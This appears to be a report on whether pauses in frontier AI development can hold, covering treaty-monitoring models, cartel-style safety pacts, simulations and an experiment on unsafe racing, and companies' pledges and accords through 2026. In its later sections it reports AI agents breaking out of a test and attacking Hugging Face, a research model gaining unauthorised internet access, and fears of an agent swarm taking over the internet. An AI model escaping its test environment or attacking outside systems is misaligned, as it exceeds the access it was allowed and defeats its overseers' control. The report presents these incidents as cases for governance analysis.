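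Computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that complies for two years and then cheats has the same capability and faces the same gap as when the agreement began, but its research starts at four times the speed, so it catches up in 5.7 months.

That catch-up time is how long the leader has to respond. As it shrinks, inspectors must find cheating faster for the threat of a renewed race to deter it, and each government's payoff after inspection costs falls.

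| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both governments would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The agreement needs a window of at least 6.9 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9, even though neither side has cheated by then and the visible gap between them is the same as on the first day.

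Inspectors can meet a fixed standard and still discover a breakout too late. Suppose the treaty requires them to discover a breakout within a year, which is soon enough when the treaty begins. If the follower breaks out at month 12 and inspectors discover it ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before the discovery.

How long the agreement remains supportable, 18.9 months here, depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. At half the cost, it is supportable until month 31.8, when a breakout could no longer catch up before the planned 36-month pause ends. At double the cost, it is never supportable. The limit falls to month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart its programme, and also if computing power doubles every three months instead of six.

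Gan also considers a treaty that requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. The requirement applies only while both comply, so it reduces the risk under cooperation but not under a breakout. In his simulation, it cuts the risk of catastrophe in a 36-month pause by 32 per cent. In the example, the same reduction lowers the risk under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent. Cooperation is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, the shortest workable window falls to 5.4 months, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The gain would disappear if verifying the research raised the cost of monitoring by more than about 27 per cent.

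These dates assume fairly mild risks. In the harsher scenario, where a race is so dangerous that the threat to restart isn't credible until month 6.1, the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4. In the milder scenario, it lasts barely past the first day unless monitoring becomes cheaper. The five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would run past all these dates, so it would need stronger terms than any in the example.

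Powell describes an older form of this difficulty, in which a state can deter its rival but becomes unwilling to keep paying for it. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union, if it continued indefinitely, "would either drive us to war" or into dictatorship. Eisenhower was thinking of a steady cost, whereas the cost in Gan's example more than doubles in two years.

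### Rivals that are more alike

An agreement is harder to keep when the two sides have similar computing power. A follower that matches the leader's computing power but trails it by six months would need only 4.4 months to catch up if it cheated on the first day. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either government will pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

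The main example is generous because the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would allow, and the follower relies on borrowed ideas for the rest of its progress. Against a rival that relies entirely on its own research, the leader needs a lead of 4.9 months if the rival has a quarter of its computing power, 7.3 months if it has half and 11.6 months if they are equal.

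Rivals at the same capability have no gap to close, so any secret advance puts the cheater ahead. Whether an agreement can start, and how long it lasts, then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a lead of six months of full-speed progress is decisive, no agreement can start. If the decisive lead is 12 months, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, and if it is 18 months, until month 22.8.

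Unequal stakes, by contrast, make the last supportable date earlier. If the leader would win 55 per cent of the control in a race instead of 50, the agreement needs a window of 8.9 months instead of 6.9 (see the section on detection), so the last supportable date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8. If the leader would win 60 per cent, the date is month 2.9.

A party far ahead would probably have both more time to respond and better odds in a race. Gan does not link the two effects. But on his figures, a wider lead that raised the leader's share of control from 50 to 60 per cent would weaken the agreement unless it also added more than four months to the follower's catch-up time.

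The leader can undo much of the damage by offering the follower a larger share of control during the pause. Gan assumes that each side has the same share under a pause as in a race. If the leader's share in a race is 55 per cent but the treaty gives the follower half during the pause, the window needed falls from 8.9 months to about 7.0, and the agreement lasts until about month 18. The concession reduces the leader's gain over a race by 0.18, to 1.38, before subtracting the cost of monitoring.

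The finding on near-equal rivals conflicts with the common view that a balance of power keeps the peace. An arms-race experiment by Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) supports that view, as does the model in *War and Peace* (Jiang, Villeval and colleagues, 2025). In the model, a rising player and an established player share a prize over 21 rounds as their relative strengths reverse. In theory, the stronger player challenges in the first eight and last eight rounds, and neither challenges in the middle five, when they are closely matched.

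The two models deal with different temptations. In Jiang and colleagues' game, peace always means an equal split, so a much stronger player gets less than it could win by a challenge. Challenges are also open and settled immediately. An AI agreement can adjust the split to the parties' strength, but it must still leave time to respond to a secret advance. Evenly matched powers may therefore find it easier to agree on terms and harder to enforce them. Stafford and Trager also find that a technology-sharing deal needs a moderate gap between the parties, which is another reason not to treat equality as the best case.

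### What the model leaves out

Gan examines each review of the agreement separately and doesn't consider how the parties expect later reviews to go. He thinks repeated renewal could make agreement easier, because a party that cheats would lose more future cooperation. But if both governments expect the pause to collapse at month 19, it is worth less to them at month 12, so each has more reason to cheat early. Tingley's experiment gives another reason for caution, because a party with a longer future ahead also loses more when its power declines.

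Leaving out renegotiation also has mixed effects. Renegotiation could give a tempted party better terms before it cheats, but it could also let a party that has already cheated bargain its way out of the punishment.

In the model, new chips arrive at a fixed rate regardless of the treaty's terms. Companies that can't train better AI models might buy fewer chips, which would lengthen the response window. But a government that saw chips as insurance against the treaty's collapse might buy more, and its rival would probably do the same.

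Other omissions mostly make the agreement look stronger than it would be. The model has no false alarms, and its inspectors cost money but expose no secrets. Discounting within each review period, which the model also leaves out, would make a late discovery less painful for the cheater. Gan therefore calls his dates the latest possible for his inputs. He also assumes the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that time also shrinks because the leader's chips are multiplying, the agreement may end at month 12.4.

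Gan chose the payoffs rather than estimating them, and they could be wrong in either direction. A government that feared a race more than Gan assumes would pay for more monitoring, as long as it was still willing to race in response to cheating. One that cared more about control would be more tempted to break out. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long a real pause would last. The finding that the window shrinks is better supported, because it follows from growing computing power and appears in every variant that has a window.

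### Slowing the clock

One remedy is to tighten the detection standard as the pause goes on. In the example, inspectors would need to find cheating about twice as fast at month 24 as at the start. Both governments would still pay for this if each unit of monitoring had become a sixth cheaper by then. That seems a modest improvement for two years of experience with inspections, but faster monitoring may also be more intrusive, which the model does not account for.

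Limits on computing power address the cause directly. If chips stopped accumulating, the follower's catch-up time would no longer shrink during the pause. It would also start above 12 months, because that estimate includes the effect of new chips arriving while the follower catches up. If the follower's computing power doubled every year instead of every six months, the window would remain above 6.9 months for the whole 36-month pause. But the same chips also serve ordinary customers, so a limit would restrict commercial use as well as secret training.

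The form of the limit matters too. Equal ceilings would let the follower catch up in computing power, which shortens the window, while equal growth rates would preserve the leader's advantage, which the follower might not accept for long. A rising party can still have reasons to agree. Fearon notes that it may limit its own new strength to avoid provoking an attack, and that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains.

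The leader can also gain time by guarding its research. Halving the rate at which its ideas reach the follower adds 2.9 months to the initial catch-up time, about twice as much as slowing the follower's own research by a quarter does.

With Gan's figures, restarting within about 25 months avoids the dangerous period. Monitoring deters a breakout until month 18.9, and after that the follower could not catch up before the scheduled restart. The follower could still narrow the gap in the last months, and a known restart date gives both sides a reason to prepare for a race.

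Restarting early also makes catastrophe more likely. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent in a full-speed race, about 7 per cent after a 24-month pause and 2.3 per cent after 36 months. These figures assume that whoever finishes first removes the danger from the other side's programme. Without that assumption, the chance after a 24-month pause is 79 per cent.

Scheduled renegotiation would let the parties combine these measures as conditions change. They could meet every six months, for example, to review the latest chip counts. Regular reviews suit a gradual shift in power because neither side ever faces one large loss, which is also why four small steps preserved the peace in the war example. At each review, the parties could change the shares just enough to keep the more tempted side in the agreement, as the villagers do in Ligon and colleagues' model.

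A review helps only if the parties use it to improve monitoring, slow the growth of computing power or make staying in the agreement more valuable, because it does not itself give the leader more time to respond. It therefore has to come early enough for the parties to agree on new terms before the old ones fail. In Gan's example, a review at month 12 would leave them almost seven months to do this, while a review at month 24 would come five months after the old terms had failed.

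The parties would also have to decide in advance what happens if a review ends without agreement. If the restrictions lapse, the party more likely to win a race can use the deadline to extract concessions. If the restrictions continue, the party that likes the existing terms can stall while the window shrinks. Neither rule would help if a breakthrough gave one side a decisive lead between reviews.

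## Whether rival developers can sustain a voluntary pact in theory and experiment

Most of the agreements discussed so far have two members. A voluntary pact to slow frontier AI would have to hold among several companies while others stayed outside it, and some members would have to show their investors results within a year or two. The usual threat, to resume racing if a member breaks the pact, is also harder to use because the race would endanger the companies that kept their word as much as the one that didn't.

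### Why large cartels are harder to hold together

In Andersson's cartel model, a firm keeps to the agreement only if its share of the profit is at least 1 − δ. If n equally patient firms split the profit evenly, each gets 1/n, so the cartel holds when

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold rises from 0.5 for two firms to 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten, because a member of a large cartel has only a small share to lose if the cartel collapses but can take the whole market for one period by cheating.

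Investors' deadlines lower δ, the weight a company gives next year's profit relative to this year's. Suppose five companies each have a δ of 0.9, but one of them sees a 30 per cent chance of running out of money each year. Its δ is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so it needs 37 per cent of the cartel's profit to keep to the agreement. The other four need 10 per cent each, so the cartel can still hold if it gives the impatient member a larger share. If two members face that risk, the five minimum shares add up to 104 per cent, and no division of the profit can keep all five in the agreement.

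### How a safety pact differs from a cartel

Two of the cartel model's assumptions fit AI poorly. A company that breaks a safety pact is unlikely to take every customer within a year, and a return to racing need not wipe out profits the way a price war does. But members of a safety pact also gain from a lower risk of disaster.

Suppose each company earns the same yearly profit under the pact as in a race, but racing carries a yearly risk of a disaster that ends everyone's profits, and the pact removes that risk. At δ = 0.9, the pact is worth ten years' profit to each member. If a cheater can double its profit for one year before the others respond, the pact holds as long as the yearly risk from racing is above about 1.2 per cent, however many members there are. If the cheater can take the whole market instead, the risk has to be at least 7 per cent with five members and 26 per cent with eight.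 Extra members therefore weaken a safety pact mainly when a cheater can take their customers.

Punishing a cheater with a permanent race also harms the companies that kept to the pact. If racing carries a 5 per cent yearly risk, a permanent race is worth only 6.9 years' profit to each company instead of ten, and in a pact of five, four innocent companies suffer this loss. Like the members of Barrett's larger environmental treaties, they would rather forgive the cheater, and a company that expects forgiveness has little reason to fear punishment.

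In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms that wait for it give up less growth. In the simplest version of the model, if safety research speeds up from half to nine-tenths of the top speed of AI development, the level of danger needed to sustain pacing falls by four-fifths. Fudenberg and Koh also suggest that an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, could work inside each company and report progress on unreleased models. A cheater would then have less time to build a lead.

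A pact cannot remove every reason to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive into three parts: companies discount the future, they ignore the danger to others, and they compete for a prize. A pact can weaken the competition and make members consider one another's losses. But even a single company that owned the whole industry would discount the future and ignore harm to the public.

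### Whether more rivals make the race more dangerous

Theorists disagree about the effect of the number of players, and the economist Polborn has published opposing results. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who each decide how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning a prize, but the loosest restrictions anyone chooses determine the risk of catastrophe for everyone. A player that is stricter than its rivals gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all choose the same level.

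How strict a pact can be depends only on what the member that values winning most will accept. Excluding that member doesn't help if it keeps developing AI.

In Polborn's model, the pressure to be reckless is greatest with two rivals, because with more of them, slightly loosening safety precautions is less likely to decide who wins. By his formula, this holds as long as the value of winning is less than the harm from a catastrophe. If the value of winning is four times that harm, the pressure is greatest with three rivals.

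A year later, Bueno de Mesquita, Polborn and colleagues found that more rivals make the race more dangerous. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. In the 2025 model, restraint uses no resources, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results. The later model's assumption of scarce resources seems closer to an industry in which companies compete for the same chips and researchers.

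An article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita work, gives Dziuda's explanation of why firms keep racing at a negative expected value when there are more than a critical number of them. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the same critical number. According to UChicago Harris, when there are few firms, more resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry.

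Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, regulation of resources, commitment devices and a cautious public project can each help in some circumstances. Commitment devices matter most for a voluntary pact. If one firm can convincingly commit to slowing down, its rivals' best response is to slow down too, and all of them may be better off. This requires no threat of punishment, so it could work even if the race is run only once. But the firm must be unable to break its promise, and the model doesn't show how a company could arrange that while its rivals were still racing.

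A higher risk of catastrophe does not necessarily make firms more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies a "suicide region", in which firms deploy AGI as fast as possible even though they expect to be worse off for it, and finds that this region grows as the risk rises. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. The two models assume different payoffs. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep earning profits when they slow down, so they have a lot to lose in a disaster. In *Strategic Preemption*, almost everything goes to the winner, so a firm that expects to lose the race has little to protect. A pact is thus more likely to hold among companies that expect to share a profitable market than among those that expect only one of them to survive.

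### Safe and unsafe development in a simulated race

The computer scientist The Anh Han and his co-authors model which strategies spread among developers over time. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) uses a version in which two developers race towards a large prize. In each round, a safe developer pays a cost and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s. The first to finish wins the prize, or they share it if they finish together. A developer that always ignores safety loses everything with probability p.

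When the prize is large, the small payoffs from each round hardly matter. Let 1 be the average payoff per round to each developer when both are safe. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast, so each averages (1 − p)s. An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets the whole prize and averages 2(1 − p)s, while the safe one gets nothing. Both developers do better when both are safe than when both are unsafe if 1 > (1 − p)s, or p > 1 − 1/s.

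Developers copy whoever is doing better, and occasionally try something at random. In a large population, safety spreads if it has the higher payoff when half the others are safe and half are unsafe. This requires 1 + 0 > 2(1 − p)s + (1 − p)s, or p > 1 − 1/(3s). The dilemma lies in between:

1 − 1/s < p < 1 − 1/(3s).

Here both developers would be better off if both developed safely, but unsafe development spreads. If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, this happens when the risk is between about 33 and 78 per cent. The table gives examples at that speed, using the report's usual letters for the payoffs.

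| Risk p | T | C | R | S | Game | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | Deadlock | Unsafe |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 70% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | Trust dilemma | Unsafe |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | Trust dilemma | Safe |

When the risk is 70 per cent, no developer gains by cheating a safe rival, but unsafe development still spreads because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one ends up with nothing. As the number of developers grows, the range of conditions in which safe development spreads on its own disappears.

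Tit-for-tat doesn't help either. A developer that uses it against an unsafe rival falls half a step behind in the first round. If both are unsafe from then on, the developer never catches up, and the rival takes the whole prize. Tit-for-tat works in an ordinary repeated game because each round counts about equally, but here a small lead determines nearly all of the payoff.

Safe developers can do better by slowing down an unsafe rival, even though this also slows them somewhat. Han and colleagues suggest reporting misconduct to the authorities and the press, or refusing to share knowledge with the offender. They also find that helping safe rivals go faster can work in several cases, without discouraging risks worth taking.

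### Sanctions for those who promised

A rule against all unsafe development can go wrong in two ways. If punishment slows the target a lot and the punisher only a little, the rule suppresses risk-taking even where the risk is low and every developer would be better off taking it. If punishment slows both equally, unsafe development remains common in much of the dilemma zone.

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model a race in which developers first choose whether to promise safety. Those who promise and then cheat face punishment from the other developer or from an institution. Those who refuse to promise are not punished, but developers willing to commit act safely only when the other developer also commits.

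Because developers who promise safety keep to it only if their rival promises too, a company that refuses to promise cannot exploit a careful rival. In the simulations, developers who openly take risks prevail when the risk is low. As the risk rises, developers who keep their promises and punish cheats prevail instead, and at the highest risks most developers are safe without promising anything. Compared with punishing all unsafe behaviour, voluntary commitments produce more safety in the dilemma zone without restricting low-risk development. If punishment is weak or burdensome to carry out, some developers promise safety and then cheat.

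The term "over-regulation" may be misleading here, because the comparison counts only the developers' payoffs, and a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If a disaster also harmed the public, a ban on unsafe development might be worthwhile at much lower risks.

A more basic objection is that the simulated agents imitate rather than plan. Their choices don't take into account whether cheating today will start a race next year, and punishers in the model punish automatically, whether or not it is worthwhile. Imitation may describe how safety practices spread through a large industry, but it poorly describes a few leading companies whose executives watch one another closely and can predict how rivals will react. The simulations therefore support making sanctions depend on a promise, but they don't show that companies would choose to impose those sanctions.

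### An AI race played for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in a similar race. They recruited 471 participants online and included 338 in the main analysis. Each participant played one of two companies and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice advanced the company by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps.

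Each player earned 1 point per round if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winning or tied player then risked a setback that wiped out all its earnings from the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

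Two players who stay safe for nine rounds earn 59 points each. If both are always unsafe, each can expect about 61 points when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 27 when it is 60 per cent and 7 when it is 90 per cent. Mutual restraint is therefore slightly worse than a race in the low-risk group and far better in the other two. But even in those two groups, players have a strong incentive to be unsafe, because a player who does so just once against a safe opponent wins the whole prize and can expect about 103 points at a maximum risk of 60 per cent, or 99 at 90 per cent.

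Participants chose unsafe development in 64 per cent of decisions after the first round when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and in 56 per cent at both 60 and 90 per cent. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that participants would choose unsafe development less often at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their general taste for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 10 per cent group was added later, and it differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. That difference may partly reflect who took part, since 69 per cent of this group came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 per cent of the other two.

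The study's main conclusions come from exploratory analysis. In one regression, an opponent's unsafe choice multiplied a player's odds of choosing unsafely in the next round by about 2.4, which would raise a 45 per cent chance to 66 per cent. In the fullest version, the factor was about 1.8 for players who had just chosen safely. But in the type of regression planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the factor fell to about 1.3, and chance could plausibly explain the effect. Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore come from pairs that were reckless from the start.

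The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker still. After a round in which both players chose the safe option, each step a player was behind raised their odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this effect was statistically significant only when the regression included the player's first move. In a simpler regression, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to make an unsafe choice.

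A game like this can isolate how people react when a rival takes a risk, without the lawyers, boards and public statements that complicate real cases, but it can't show how strongly a company would react. The players couldn't talk or make a pact, each race had only two players, and one player's setback did not harm the other. Fernández Domingos and Han propose adding commitments and monitoring in later experiments, which would test a pact more directly. For now, the study suggests that restraint is fragile without a pact when a small lead wins everything.

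### Small outsiders and large leaders

A small developer has more reason than a large one to stay outside a pact. Suppose a company with 2 per cent of the industry's profits could raise its share to 6 per cent by racing. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, it would join only if it thought racing carried a yearly risk of disaster above about 22 per cent. A leader that could raise its share from 40 to 60 per cent would stay in at any risk above about 5.6 per cent. Racing would triple the small company's share but raise the leader's by only half, and the small company has less to lose in a disaster.

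The large companies are unlikely to abandon a valuable pact just to punish a small rival, and at first they may not need to. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most advanced system, so a company far behind can race without increasing the danger. A pact could therefore leave small developers alone until they approach the frontier. If several reach it while the members wait, the members would need to bring them into the pact or restrain them some other way.

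Members comply because they expect future profits from the agreement, and outsiders' growth also reduces those profits. In the cartel model with five members and δ = 0.9, the agreement fails if outsiders take more than about 11 per cent of the members' remaining market each year. Above that rate, each member gains more by cheating now than by sharing a shrinking market.

The leader has the most profit to lose in a disaster, which is a reason to stay in the pact, but a pause lets others catch up. If it expects to win the race safely, the threat that others will resume racing hardly matters to it. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the leader has a reason to seek regulation instead, since rules that bind every company would let it slow down without losing ground to those outside the pact. Smaller companies may suspect that the leader mainly wants to protect its position, and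 the model does not rule that out.

### Punishment by rivals and pressure from others

Companies need a punishment that hurts the cheater more than everyone else. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary that arranges for companies to share computing power and data, charges a fee to cover the added danger from faster progress, and excludes cheaters from future deals. Members could then punish a cheater without resuming the race. The proposal assumes that sharing is worth much more than the fee and that companies would find direct deals too costly to arrange. A company so far ahead that it didn't need others' data would lose little if excluded, and antitrust law may limit what rivals can agree to.

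Customers, employees and governments can also penalize cheating. In the cartel model, a five-member pact needs a δ of at least 0.8, so it fails at 0.7. An immediate penalty worth about 1.7 years of a member's normal profit, whether a fine or lost contracts, would be enough to restore it. The penalty spares the companies that complied, but a pact that needs it is no longer fully self-enforcing.

Customers, employees and governments can each press a company to keep its promises. Customers can leave only if they learn that the company cheated and have a good alternative, and many may prefer the faster product. Employees often learn of cheating earlier, and a promise is more believable when staff would resign if the company broke it. Fudenberg and Koh cite a statement on pacing the frontier that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026. Governments can impose liability, and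 *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that well-designed liability law can deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential. Since nobody could collect damages after an extinction, the law would have to impose the cost on the company beforehand.

When companies hold back, it may be hard to tell whether they do so because of their rivals or because of outside pressure. The best evidence comes when one member openly breaks the pact. If the others then start racing, they were probably relying on mutual restraint. If they still hold back, the threat of renewed racing may have mattered little, and they may be restrained by customers, staff, the law or their own fear of the technology.

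## What AI developers have pledged and how far the pledges have held

No two frontier AI companies have publicly bound themselves to slow down together, so none has yet had the chance to break such a pact. Since 2023 they have made many looser promises, alone and in groups. Whether such a promise can restrain a rival depends on how precise the duty is, whether others can see a breach, what follows a breach, and who has to give something up to keep it. A promise that requires no sacrifice is easy to keep, so rivals learn little from it about what the company would do if restraint meant falling behind.

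### The first pledges and their scores

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, voluntarily promised the White House that they would check that their AI products are safe before releasing them (*Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules*, Associated Press, 2023). Eight more companies joined in September (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, White House, 2023), and Apple followed in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to let outsiders test their models and to protect the models' weights from theft. The commitments did not limit how fast the companies could build AI, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

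In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a scoring guide based on the commitments to grade all 16 companies on what they had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. The method measures disclosure, so a company can score badly by keeping good security private or score well by publishing a policy it ignores. Disclosure still matters a great deal in a pact among rivals, because a company can't reassure competitors with precautions they never see.

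The Seoul commitments of May 2024 came closer to a duty to stop. Sixteen companies, later 20, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. But each company sets its own level and judges its own models. In 2025 METR counted 12 companies with published policies of this kind, though publishing a policy doesn't show that a company would stop.

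### Promises to pause that depend on rivals

OpenAI's charter contains one of the oldest promises to stop racing. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it. The legal researcher Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the charter never defines such a project. It explains "close" only with an example, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Nobody outside OpenAI could therefore tell whether the duty had arisen.

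Later pledges had clearer triggers, but two leading companies have since loosened theirs. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its safeguards against severe risks. The company may now relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to say so publicly. Anthropic pledged in 2023 not to train more dangerous models until suitable safeguards were ready. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would now delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

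A conditional promise to pause protects the public less than an unconditional one, but it can be a better offer to a rival. Competitors have a reason to pause if the company will pause only when they do, but none if it will pause regardless. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a conditional offer from Anthropic, which expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic wanted several well-resourced companies, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check on one another.

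This is an expectation, which is weaker than a commitment, and nobody has yet built the checks that would activate it. A critic at Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will" in *Same Song, New Ticker*. The record so far supports this criticism. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking every developer to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused, because, as Felstead observes, none could be confident that the others would follow.

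### Endorsements in 2026

In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of the leading AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They wrote that every company and every country faces pressure not to slow down alone, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

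The signatories asked for the ability to slow AI development, though, without asking anyone to use it, and their signatures don't bind their employers. They also disagree about what to do with that ability. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

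On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI progress itself to slow. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

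His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies seek terms with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

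Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately because it needed no one else's consent. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Amodei ranked possible agreements between governments by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Next would come shared testing before release, then a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and finally a full pause.

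Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that support arrived within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company, SpaceX, had absorbed the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators.

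Amodei, Altman and Musk described different kinds of slowdown. Amodei wants limits on development itself, while Altman expects progress to slow because safety checks and monitoring are costly. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Under Musk's version, every company could keep racing in private, which is how a cheater builds its lead in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

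### What the companies signed together

Seventeen days after the essay, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it again, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports.

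Parts of the accord are easy to check, such as whether a company has an auditor and a board committee. It is harder to judge whether a company's controls are good enough because, as Business Standard noted in *US AI accord*, the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. The auditors report to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which implies no legal obligation.

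The accord's main gap in addressing a race is that it does not limit the speed of AI development. A signer could have doubled its pace the next day without violating the accord. The most useful clause may be the promise to meet regularly and set common standards, since firmer terms could build on it. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

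Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft did sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, seven other companies and six countries, including France and Canada. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts could help rivals learn of one another's failures. But because testing is promised only "where appropriate", a company could skip a test and still claim to have kept its promise.

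Governments have also made arrangements with individual companies. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government test their powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August the leading companies and the White House settled on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials kept the framework's contents private, which annoyed smaller developers. A government that tested every leading model could eventually vouch for each company to the others, but it would first have to tell the companies what it was testing for.

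### Pauses that companies took alone

OpenAI has stopped some of its work at least twice. After the July attack, it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and delayed work on its next model, Astra, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*). Its president, Greg Brockman, has also described a security sprint that halted a quarter of its production engineering projects (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

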